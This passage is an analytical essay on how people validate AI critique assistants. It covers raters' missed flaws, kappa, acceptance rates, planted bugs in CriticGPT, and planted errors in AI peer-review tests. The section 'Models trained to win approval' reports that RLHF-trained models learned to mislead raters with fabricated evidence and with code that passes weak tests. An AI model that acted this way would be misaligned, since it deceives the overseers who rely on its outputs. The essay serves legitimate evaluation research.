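The simple formula assumes every flag is correct. False flags usually make the estimate too high, because two groups are unlikely to make the same false claim. If five of the summaries that only the freelancers flagged and five that only the authors flagged were actually faithful, the estimate would fall to 30 × 38 / 24, or about 48.

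The formula also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that one group finding a flaw doesn't make the other group more likely to find it. These assumptions usually make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 flawed summaries, 50 with obvious flaws and 50 with subtle ones, and each group catches 95% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. Each group will find about 52.5, and both will find about 45.6, almost all of them obvious. The estimate is 52.5 × 52.5 / 45.6, or about 60, instead of 100.

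The overlap is large because both groups found the obvious flaws, but the formula treats a large overlap as evidence that they find most flaws of any kind. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count cases of a disease from two overlapping registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, warns that the count will be too low if a case in one register is more likely to be in the other. It recommends using at least three sources, because two aren't enough to check whether they depend on each other.

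The assisted freelancers can serve as a third source. They found 50 unfaithful summaries, 29 of which the unaided freelancers had also found. The authors had found 20 of those 29 (69%) and 15 of the other 21 (71%). If obviousness explained most of the overlap, the authors should have found a much larger share of the 29 than of the 21. In the example with 100 flawed summaries, the two shares would be 94% and 39%.

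So there is no sign of strong correlation, and 63 may be a reasonable estimate of how many summaries have errors that a careful reader has some chance of noticing. The check is imperfect because the authors decided which of the assisted freelancers' flags were real. It also misses errors so subtle that hardly anyone in any group would find them. And the formula counts summaries rather than errors, so it treats two groups that flagged the same summary for different errors as having found the same error.

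### High kappa with half the flaws missing

A mix of obvious and subtle flaws can also produce a high kappa. Suppose three raters independently judge 1,000 sentences, of which 100 have an obvious flaw, 100 have a subtle flaw and 800 are sound. Each rater catches 95% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, and flags 1% of the sound sentences.

Two raters give the same label to 95.7% of the sentences. Each flags 113 of the 1,000, so they would agree on 80.0% by chance, and kappa is (0.957 − 0.800) / (1 − 0.800), or about 0.78. By majority vote, the three raters catch 99 of the obvious flaws but only three of the subtle ones. The majority therefore labels almost half of the flawed sentences sound, even though kappa is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

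Raters can agree and still miss a flaw when their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to be wrong about the same sentences. This can happen even if they don't copy each other, because some sentences are harder to judge than others. When one rater misses a subtle flaw, the next will usually miss it too, and their ratings will agree.

These shared misses make kappa much higher. The table compares the example with raters who find as many flaws on average but have the same 52.5% chance of catching each one, and with raters who never catch a subtle flaw.

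| Chance that a rater catches a flaw | Kappa | Flaws caught by a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% for every flaw | 0.42 | 54% |
| 95% if obvious, 10% if subtle | 0.78 | 51% |
| 95% if obvious, 0% if subtle | 0.86 | 50% |

Kappa rises from 0.78 to 0.86 when the raters lose what little ability they had to find subtle flaws. Someone choosing between these groups by kappa would pick the raters in the last row, who catch the fewest flaws.

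Hiring more raters doesn't help under majority rule. With five raters like those in the example, the majority would catch about one subtle flaw instead of three, because most of them would be even less likely to notice any given flaw. Counting a flaw as real when any one rater flags it would catch more, but would also accept more of the wrong flags discussed in the previous section.

Dawid and Skene's method wouldn't solve the problem either. It assumes that raters make mistakes independently given a sentence's true label, so it would label most of the subtly flawed sentences as sound and estimate that all three raters were very accurate.

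### Rechecking other datasets

As of 2026, no one seems to have directly repeated the three-group experiment with new stories, but several teams have found errors in other datasets that human raters had already labeled.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) rechecked summaries from DeFacto, a dataset in which earlier raters had explained the factual errors they found. The researchers used a language model to flag possible further errors, then decided which were real. The number of known errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the earlier raters had called consistent, 128 had errors.

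The researchers saw the model's suggestions, which may have persuaded them, as GPT-4 persuaded the assisted freelancers. They did remove 181 summaries they couldn't decide on. Two of them checked 150 examples and agreed on 88%, but that doesn't rule out persuasion if both saw the same suggestions.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used a better check. They had language models relabel samples from four datasets about factual consistency. Two of the researchers then judged the examples where the models' label differed from the original, without seeing either label. In the summarization sample, the labels differed for 39.4% of the examples, and the researchers found that 16.9% of all the original labels were wrong. The original raters were therefore right in more than half of the cases where the labels differed.

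Some of those wrong labels were false alarms rather than missed flaws. The check also misses any example where the models and the original raters made the same mistake. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) describes a procedure with the same gap. Two annotators labeled each summary sentence, and annotators reviewed the label if any of five language models disagreed. If the annotators and all five models missed a flaw, nobody reviewed the label.

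Raters may also miss errors because they judge the summary as a whole. A three-sentence summary with one false sentence is unfaithful by the usual definition, but a rater may accept it because it is mostly right. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested this with four existing datasets that have one human label per summary. Five language models judged each sentence, and the researchers compared each summary's human label with the average of its sentence judgments and with a strict score, which is zero if any sentence is false.

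In two of the datasets, the human labels correlated better with the average than with the strict score for all five models. In the other two, this held for only three. Sentences that a model wrongly flags could produce the same pattern, because they distort the strict score more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated the models' error rates by hand and calculated that they were low enough for the comparison to be valid.

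They also looked at summaries that people had labeled faithful although all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the dataset. A manual check of up to 25 of them per dataset found that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. The check was small, and the reviewer looked only at flagged sentences, which may have made the reviewer more likely to judge them unfaithful.

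Raters who share the habit of accepting a mostly correct summary will agree with each other and miss the same local errors. Rating each sentence separately should prevent this, but the unaided freelancers in *STORYSUMM* did that and still missed errors, so the habit can't be the only cause.

Raters also miss flaws through simple oversight. For *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of news, then revise finished sets of marks. Some sets were the translator's own, though the researchers didn't tell them so. Translators deleted only about 10% of their own marks, but they added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. On a second reading, they recognized errors they had missed on the first.

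Translators who revised a colleague's marks added even more, between 55% and 59%. In both language pairs, the revised marks also agreed better with marks from people outside the group that produced them. In one such comparison for Chinese to English, F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.36. This is better evidence of improvement than agreement reached in discussion, because people who had not seen each other's work were finding more of the same errors.

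The translators sometimes trusted the existing marks too much. Riley and colleagues added false marks to one document in each language pair, on words that none of the three original raters had marked. The translators left 13% of these false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. The rate varied greatly between translators, one of whom kept 79% of the false marks.

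## Is it circular to test a critique assistant against the raters it is meant to help?

Developers build critique assistants because raters miss flaws, and then they often ask raters whether the assistant's critiques are right. The objection to this goes as follows:

1. Raters working alone miss many flaws, so they need an assistant.
2. The assistant's critiques count as valid if raters accept them.
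3. The evidence for the assistant therefore comes from the same people whose judgment was too weak to manage without it.

The objection fairly describes some studies, but it doesn't show that their assistants are bad. Raters who miss a flaw may still correctly judge a critique that points it out, so the objection succeeds only if raters are also poor at judging critiques. Counting the critiques they accepted doesn't show how well they judge them.

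### The labelers behind OpenAI's assistant

Saunders and colleagues relied on the same pool of labelers at almost every stage. They trained a model to imitate 15,277 critiques of summaries that the labelers had written. The labelers also judged the model's critiques, and the model learned to predict their verdicts. In the main experiment, the researchers used this prediction, which they call a helpfulness score, to sort the critiques they showed to labelers.

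In that experiment, labelers read a long passage and a summary of one aspect of it, then listed as many critiques as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the assistant, along with their scores. The assisted labelers could copy any of these into their own list with a click, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied.

Labelers with the assistant listed about 50% more critiques than labelers working alone. They criticized 78% of the summaries that the model itself had written, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

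These results show that labelers accepted the suggestions, not that the suggestions were right. A labeler who has just read eight complaints will probably think less of a summary, even if half of them are petty. Labelers were also sometimes careless. One recorded a critical error, that soldiers had taken a girl's father and not her mother, and still gave the summary a 7, which was supposed to mean perfect.

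Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this problem and list "lack of ground truth" as a limitation. They also say that some critiques found with assistance were unimportant, and warn that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

Agreement was about 75% when people compared critiques by helpfulness, no higher than when they compared answers. This weakly counts against the project's assumption that a critique is easier to judge than the text it criticizes. But two people can agree that both critiques are valid and still disagree about which is more helpful, so the 75% figure is weak evidence of how well people can tell valid critiques from invalid ones.

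An assistant trained on labelers' critiques can teach those same labelers something if their mistakes are mostly lapses of attention. If five labelers each have an independent 27% chance of noticing a flaw, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them will notice it. An assistant trained on all their critiques could learn to point out flaws that any one of them might notice, including to the labelers who missed them.

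This doesn't work for a flaw that no labeler notices, because no critique in the training data mentions it. Saunders and colleagues draw a similar distinction between occasional carelessness and systematic bias. They add that their model, which learned only by imitation, is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. That probably made it less likely to mislead the labelers, but it also limited the flaws it could show them.

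### What an acceptance rate measures

Raters can accept a critique because it is valid or because they failed to notice that it isn't. The share of critiques they accept is

$$A = v\,s + (1-v)\,f$$

Here $v$ is the share of the assistant's critiques that are valid, $s$ is the rate at which raters accept valid critiques, and $f$ is the rate at which they accept invalid ones. The table compares two invented assistants, and the second writes more persuasively.

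| | Careful assistant | Persuasive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques that are valid ($v$) | 80% | 65% |
| Valid critiques that a rater accepts ($s$) | 80% | 95% |
| Invalid critiques that a rater accepts ($f$) | 20% | 60% |
| **All critiques that a rater accepts ($A$)** | **68%** | **83%** |
| Accepted critiques that are valid | 94% | 75% |
| Raw agreement between two independent raters | 68% | 77% |

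The persuasive assistant has the higher acceptance rate even though almost twice as many of its critiques are invalid. Raters also agree with each other more often about its critiques, so anyone comparing the assistants by either acceptance or raw agreement would choose the worse one. Kappa would be low for both, at 0.26 for the careful assistant and 0.20 for the persuasive one.

Using a majority vote of three independent raters instead of a single rater cuts the share of invalid critiques that pass from 20% to 10% for the careful assistant, but raises it from 60% to 65% for the persuasive one. Voting makes the more common judgment more likely to win, and most raters accept the persuasive assistant's invalid critiques.

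Rearranging the formula gives the valid share:

$$v = \frac{A-f}{s-f}$$

A study that reports only the share of critiques raters accept ($A$) has one equation with three unknowns: the share of critiques that are valid, the share of valid critiques raters accept ($s$), and the share of invalid critiques they accept ($f$). Suppose raters accept 68% of an assistant's critiques, and we know that $s$ is between 80% and 95% and $f$ is between 20% and 60%. The valid share could be anywhere from 23% to 80%. Without those limits on $s$ and $f$, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

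With several votes on each critique, Dawid and Skene's method could estimate all three quantities if raters made their mistakes independently. But they may make the same mistakes, since an invalid critique with a plausible quotation may fool nearly all of them, while a clumsy one fools hardly any. The method could then sort critiques by how convincing they are instead of by whether they are valid.

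Raters' acceptance of critiques ranks two assistants correctly if raters find both equally persuasive and accept valid critiques more often than invalid ones. Equal persuasiveness might be a reasonable assumption for two versions of an assistant that write in the same style, but it is a bad one if a developer has trained one of them to win acceptance.

The formula also shows that such training would reward a gain in persuasiveness more than an equal gain in validity. If an assistant becomes more persuasive and both $s$ and $f$ rise by 10 percentage points, acceptance rises by 10 points regardless of how many critiques are valid. If the valid share rises by 10 points instead, acceptance rises by only 6 points for the careful assistant and 3.5 for the persuasive one. Validity might still be easier to improve than persuasiveness.

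To estimate the valid share $v$, researchers need to measure $s$ and $f$ with critiques whose validity they already know. If they mixed 100 valid and 100 invalid critiques into the work, their estimate of $v$ for either assistant would typically be off by about six points. But the invalid critiques would have to be as convincing as the assistant's own mistakes. If they were easier to reject, the measured $f$ would be too low, and the assistant would look better than it is.

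### A flaw known in advance

Saunders and colleagues tried to avoid this circularity with reference flaws, which are flaws known beforehand. They asked labelers to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that would take readers a long time to find, and to describe the flaw. These writers later checked whether other labelers had found it.

Labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the assistant and 27% of the time without it. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its own standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance.

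This is good evidence that the assistant helped, because the writer had recorded the flaw before anyone accepted a critique of it. If the assistant had merely made labelers more willing to complain, their extra complaints would rarely have matched that particular flaw. But the help was limited, since labelers with the assistant still missed more than half of the intended flaws.

The writers then judged whether the labelers' critiques were valid. They accepted 71% of those written with assistance and 73% of those written without, so the assistant didn't noticeably lower the quality of what labelers wrote. Because labelers wrote more critiques with assistance, the average number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

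The number of invalid critiques must have risen too. If the percentages apply to all the critiques combined, labelers wrote about 0.85 critiques per summary without the assistant and 1.35 with it, so invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. A person revising a summary can ignore bad advice, but a developer who trains a model on every critique would be using more invalid ones as well as more valid ones.

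### What one writer has to decide

The figures of 71% and 73% depend on the judgment of the labelers who wrote the misleading summaries. In one published example, the passage describes the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and Ministry of Internal Affairs. The writer made the honest summary misleading by changing "the police service" to "the judges". The labeler working alone missed the change, but the labeler with the assistant caught it using one of the assistant's critiques.

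But both versions also say that the Prosecutor's Office protects ordinary citizens. A labeler who read the honest version objected that the passage doesn't list this among the office's duties. If the labeler is right, the misleading version has a second flaw that its writer didn't intend, and that same writer would have judged any critique that pointed it out.

It can also be hard to decide whether a critique matches the intended flaw. Another passage is about Sarah, whose conversion to Judaism was revoked because she wore pants and left her hair uncovered. The misleading summary leaves out the pants and the hair. The assistant's critique mentions them, but only after saying that a different sentence is wrong, which the writer had also included in the honest summary. A strict reader would say the critique attacks the wrong sentence, while a generous one would say it names the missing facts.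 The labeler used it although the assistant scored it at only 0.23.

The intended flaws also varied in difficulty. For at least two passages, the misleading answer was "No answer", meaning that the passage did not cover the subject. The labeler working alone noticed the error both times. The 45% and 27% are averages over easier and harder flaws, and the flaws that models produce on their own may be easier or harder to find.

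Still, the assistant also helped with at least one flaw that nobody had planted. An honest summary of a story said that the narrator was looking for a coworker at "the court". A labeler working alone found nothing wrong and gave it 7 out of 7. Another labeler, using the assistant, noted that the two men worked at a golf course. Anyone with the story can check this, so we don't need to trust either labeler.

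In the paper's summarization task, labelers accepted more critiques from larger models. By the formula, this could mean that larger models write more valid critiques or more persuasive ones. Persuasion makes no difference on the paper's artificial tasks, where a program rather than a rater checks each critique. Saunders and colleagues generally saw similar improvements there, but less consistently, and they say they have no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental.

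They also tested whether a critique's helpfulness score, which predicts whether raters will accept it, could pick out misleading summaries. For each pair of an honest and a misleading summary, they generated several critiques of each summary and used the highest score as a sign that the summary was bad. This worked better as they generated more critiques, but never as well as directly predicting whether a labeler would find any flaw in the summary. They suspect that petty critiques got higher helpfulness scores than serious ones. Raters can accept a petty critique, but it is often just as true of the honest summary.

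### The test against five people

Before settling on this design, Saunders and colleagues had labelers compare answers, some with the help of critiques and some without. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the truth and checked whether critiques brought a single person closer to it.

Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small and could have been noise. The researchers gave up on the test because it needed much more labeling to show any effect.

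A clearer result would also have been hard to interpret, because the five people worked without the assistant, which was supposed to make people more accurate. If each had looked for the intended flaws and independently noticed them 27% of the time, a majority would have noticed the flaw in only 13% of the summaries. A single labeler with the assistant noticed it in 45%, so a majority vote would have counted most of that labeler's correct findings as mistakes.

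Comparing answers is a different task from finding flaws, so these numbers don't describe what happened in the abandoned test. They show that a group is a good standard only when most of its members would be right on their own.

### Is a flaw easier to judge than to find?

The main reply to the circularity objection is that raters need help to find flaws but can judge them well enough once they see them. Saunders and colleagues compare this to problems in computer science where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. In one of their artificial tasks, an answer must meet a long list of logical conditions. A critique names one condition that the answer does not meet, so a reader needs to check only that condition.

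Some critiques of a summary are harder to check than others. A rater can confirm that soldiers took the father, not the mother, by finding one sentence in the passage. But to confirm that the passage never says prosecutors protect ordinary citizens, the rater has to read all of it, which takes about as much work as finding the flaw without help.

Complaints about missing content, which made up the majority of the OpenAI model's critiques, can depend on what a rater thinks a summary needs. One summary said that Noël Oakeshott had four children, and the assistant objected that it should have named them. The labeler accepted this, but another labeler could have rejected it without misreading anything if they thought a short account of her family didn't need the names.

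The reply also assumes that raters can resist a critique that sounds right but is wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured something close to this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty crowd workers each judged 20 claims from a set of 200, half of them true and half false according to Wikipedia. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors had tried to write claims that would fool people, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons."

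Some workers saw only the claim. Others saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) of why the claim was true or false, or both. Another group saw two explanations by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it. When ChatGPT gave a single explanation, its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

The table shows how often the workers reached the same verdict as the single explanation, whether or not they had seen it. The first column corresponds to $s$ and the second to $f$. The second is 100% minus the workers' accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong, since a worker who was also wrong must have given the same answer.

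| What workers saw besides the claim | Same verdict when ChatGPT was right | Same verdict when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 44% |

Overall, the explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, and workers took about a minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, workers followed it about two-thirds of the time. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it.

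Showing workers the source passages did not reliably fix this. Workers who saw both the passages and a wrong explanation still followed the explanation 57% of the time, and the difference from 65% was not statistically significant. Raters who judge critiques of summaries are in a similar position, since they also have the source and a confident comment.

These rates also show how insensitive the acceptance rate can be to the assistant's accuracy. With explanations that are right 78% of the time, workers would accept about 82% of them, which is close to the share that are right. If only half of the explanations had been right and workers had been equally trusting, they would still have accepted 76%, a drop of only six points for a 28-point drop in accuracy.

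Showing workers arguments both for and against a claim made them trust wrong explanations less, but it also made them reject more right ones. ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. For example, it misled some workers by writing that a baseball manager ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. Showing raters a rebuttal alongside each critique could similarly make them reject more correct critiques.

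Si and colleagues' experiment used an old model, deliberately tricky claims, and crowd workers with no special knowledge, so the 65% figure shouldn't be applied to other raters. Explaining a verdict on a claim is also slightly different from criticizing a text. But the experiment does show that people who can use a correct explanation may be unable to recognize an incorrect one.

### Models trained to win approval

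In Si and colleagues' experiment, when workers caught a wrong explanation without the passages, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. Training on human approval could remove this clue, since people disapprove of contradictions.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects raters. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that score well on an automatic stand-in for human judgment. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answer, and another to write short programs, then asked people whether the outputs were correct.

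For the stories, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The figures below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, signal trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
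| Stories, signal trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, signal based on two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised people's overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. The raters had not become lazier, since on the programs they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests after training.

The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently than the original model did, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, it fabricated statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first. Training had rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and raters also tended to check programs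 with easy tests.

In the story task, the correct answers themselves came from raters, three to five people who had no time limit. That is a better standard than one person with three minutes, but readers with more time can still share a misunderstanding. The programs had a firmer standard, an average of 34 tests per problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge that paper's training procedure. They found that the code cut the stories off so early that about 86% to 88% of the examples they checked no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the answers was never given the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the scoring program could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

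They repeated the training for the version with general chatbot preferences, but gave both programs the full story and used a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. When they removed the added information but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the score rose. The original result may therefore also depend on the older model or on other details.

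Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part of the study with human raters, and they don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading to this extent, but people still accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. That finding matters more for validating an assistant, because it shows that $f$ isn't a fixed trait of the raters and that the same kind of people can be much easier to fool when the writing changes.

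Human raters can also make a mistake that resembles the faulty setup. A rater who doesn't check a critique against the passage has the same information as the scoring program, and can only reward critiques that sound right. Saunders and colleagues told labelers to read only as much of the passage as they needed to write their critiques, which saves time but lets them decide how much checking is enough.

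Wen and colleagues studied answers, but it seems fair to infer that their result also applies to critique assistants, since a critique is also an argument that somebody approves or rejects. However, OpenAI's 2022 assistant had only imitated human critiques, and its labelers' work stayed at 71% valid, so there is no sign that it had learned to mislead them.

### Agreement after a machine marks the errors

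Some researchers put a machine's criticisms into the rating form and let raters edit them, instead of asking raters to vote on them. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried this with 21 professional translators, who marked errors in English-to-German translations. A program based on GPT-4 had already marked possible errors. The translators could delete or change its marks or add their own, and then scored each translation from 0 to 100.

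Translators who started from the program's marks ended up with 1.63 errors per segment, close to the program's own 1.51, while those who started from unmarked text marked 0.45. Translators who started from the program's marks also gave lower scores on average, 76.7 compared with 81.8. They agreed with each other much more, which Zouhar and colleagues take as a sign of better annotation.

Some of that agreement would arise even if nobody read the translations. Suppose two translators each keep 84% of the program's marks at random and add none of their own. For any mark that one keeps, there is an 84% chance that the other keeps it too. They would agree on most marks, including any false ones, because they started from the same list. False marks were more likely because the researchers had set the program to mark too much rather than too little.

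Zouhar and colleagues checked that the translators were paying attention by inserting nonsense into some translations, such as "the meeting squirrels are never", and leaving it unmarked. Translators marked the nonsense 71% of the time when they had the program's other marks and 56% of the time when they didn't. However, they lowered their score for the damaged translation in 76% of cases with the program's marks, compared with 86% without them.

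After a text with an unmarked error like this, translators kept 73% of the program's suggestions in the next document, down from 84% in the document just before it. They seem to have noticed the mistake and trusted the program a little less.

These checks show that the translators could find an error the program had missed, but not whether they would reject one it had made up, which is what $f$ measures. The false marks in the study by Riley and colleagues did test this, and professional translators left 13% or 25% of them unchanged, depending on the language pair. That is much lower than the 65% for crowd workers with ChatGPT's explanations, though the tasks are too different to say how much of the gap is due to expertise. The freelancers in *STORYSUMM*, who also accepted some of GPT-4's false suggestions, had to check each one against a whole story.

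The figure of 1.63 errors may well be closer to the truth than 0.45, because translators working alone miss many errors. Agreement among people who saw the same marks can't establish this. Showing how many of the extra errors are real would require translators who had never seen the marks, or a test with planted errors.

### Who checked the critique benchmarks

Datasets that test how well models write or judge critiques have the same weakness when their labels record what people accepted. *CriticEval*, *The Critique of Critique* and *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* all rely on such human verdicts. The people who gave them may have judged well, but their agreement doesn't show how often they would have accepted a convincing but wrong critique.

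This circularity is hard to fix afterwards. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, adjudicators mostly sided with language models over the original human labels. To find out whether the models' explanations had informed or misled the adjudicators, the researchers would have needed some explanations they knew were wrong.

The problem gets worse when developers use such a benchmark to choose an automatic judge that will replace the raters. Suppose the benchmark consists of critiques by the persuasive assistant from the earlier table, each labeled by one rater. A judge that is always right about whether a critique is valid would match the rater's label 76% of the time, while one that accepts every critique would match 83%. The developers would therefore choose the judge that accepts everything.

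## What other evidence can show that a criticism is right?

Researchers can check critiques against flaws that were recorded before anyone wrote a critique. A judge that accepts every critique would fail this test. Saunders and colleagues ran a small version by having labelers plant flaws in summaries. OpenAI later used the idea on a much larger scale, mainly with computer code.

### Bugs planted by contractors

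*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to critique ChatGPT's answers. For most of the training data, a contractor took Python code that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a code review. The contractor also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

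The same contractor then read several critiques of the altered code and scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it included a nitpick or a made-up problem. OpenAI explains that the person who had planted the bug could easily tell whether a critique had caught it. But one of the critiques was the contractor's own description of the bug, and contractors usually scored theirs higher than independent raters did. In the final evaluation, nobody rated a critique they had written. Raters saw the original description of the bug, but not who had written each critique.

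Raters agreed clearly more on whether a critique mentioned the bug planted in the code than on whether the critique was comprehensive, petty or partly made up. When they compared two critiques, they often disagreed about which was better if the code came from ordinary ChatGPT data and the form described no bug. They agreed considerably more if the code had a planted bug and the form described it.

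Raters had the description, so they only had to check whether another text described the same problem. Crowd workers were also fairly consistent at a similar task, checking whether a summary contained a listed fact. The agreement shows that the question was clear. The better reason to trust the answer is that a contractor had changed the code and knew what the change would break, and anyone could confirm this by running the code.

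CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. On this code, raters preferred models' critiques to people's more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. A rater had already caught each of these bugs once, so they were probably easier for people to find.

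Training on planted bugs also taught the basic version of CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely planted.

The researchers also trained critics without planted bugs, and these did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that raters' low agreement about unaltered code made the training signal less reliable. But GPT-4, not people, scored this comparison. Planted bugs also supplied most of the training data, so the critics trained without them may have done worse because they had less data.

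In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. They couldn't run the code, but the researchers knew the answer from test suites. Critiques didn't help significantly. The researchers think the bugs were too hard for the critic, because the model had needed many attempts to produce any correct solutions. Even so, the result shows that an assistant that is good at finding planted bugs can be of little use on other code.

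### Answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, so this experiment is the closest to summaries and essays. When CriticGPT found a problem with an answer, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

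The 24% covers only answers that the critic had faulted, so it doesn't show that critiques helped people find four times as many problems. If the critic had faulted a quarter of all the answers, the problems found would amount to 6% of the total, the same as in the check without critiques. If it had faulted 60% of them, the figure would be about 14%. Even in the first case, the critiques would have saved work, because contractors would have known which answers to reread.

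The critique may also have persuaded some contractors that a good answer was bad. The researchers hadn't planted a flaw, so the 24% is an acceptance rate and has the same problems as other acceptance rates. To separate these effects, they could have had other contractors review the same faulted answers without the critiques, and included some critiques they knew were wrong among the ones they showed.

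### Errors planted in research papers

Most of the recent tests with planted errors use research papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several language models and two commercial services review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors and made 512 comments. If it used one comment per error found, the other 441 were about something else. Some of those may be right, since the original papers had their own problems, but the test can't show how many.

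A test with planted flaws measures how many known flaws an assistant catches, but not whether its other criticisms are valid. An assistant can score higher on such a test by making more criticisms. McAleese and colleagues found that critics were more likely to catch a bug when they made more claims, and that the models that invented more problems also caught more real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compares earlier AI review systems and benchmarks, and lists only one that controlled for false positives.

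*To Err Is Human* (2025) tries to assess both the mistakes an AI checker misses and the false alarms it raises. The checker looked for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. The researchers planted 90 mistakes to see how many it would find. They also had people check mistakes it reported in the published text, and the people confirmed 263 of them. The planted mistakes help measure what the checker misses, but the count of 263 still depends on people's ability to reject plausible false alarms.

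The AAAI, which runs a large AI conference, evaluated a trial of AI reviews for its 2026 meeting in two ways. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the review system caught more planted errors than a language model used by itself. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The planted-error test is better evidence of accuracy than the survey, because a detailed and confident review may seem accurate to someone who hasn't checked it.

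Whether a planted error is really an error can also be uncertain. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, had one language model write errors for papers from eight fields and another filter out changes that were harmless or looked like typos. The researchers checked 40 of the remaining errors by hand and judged 33 to be real, 2 not real and 5 ambiguous. If the whole set is similar, a perfect reviewer who flagged only real errors would score between 82.5% and 95%. The best system in the study found 71.6%.

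Someone must also decide whether a comment matches the planted error. Nguyen and colleagues used the same language model that had written the errors. They acknowledge that models may tend to plant the kinds of mistake that other models detect, in which case the 71.6% would be too high for the errors that human experts care about.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Scores depend heavily on which errors researchers plant. Current models found nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so he made it harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. In the final set, the systems together found 93 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, he removed the details of the study's preregistration (a plan that researchers file before collecting data) and a statement that the paper reported every measure, and no system flagged either omission.

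When researchers delete something from a text, they know what is missing, and they could test summaries this way by removing an important fact from a good one. But knowing what was removed doesn't show that the text needed it. A psychologist would probably say the statement about measures was needed, whereas readers of a story summary might disagree about whether a deleted subplot mattered.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert 713 errors into machine learning papers, each meant to invalidate a key claim. GPT-5 included the right passage in its ten best guesses for 39.1% of the errors. The figures for GPT-5.5 are much higher, but they come from different errors and a different scoring method, so the gap is weak evidence of how much models improved.

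The share of flaws an assistant catches also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose it catches 80% of false statements and 30% of omissions. It will catch 55% of the flaws if researchers plant equal numbers of each, but only 40% in ordinary texts if four-fifths of the flaws there are omissions and the rest are false statements.

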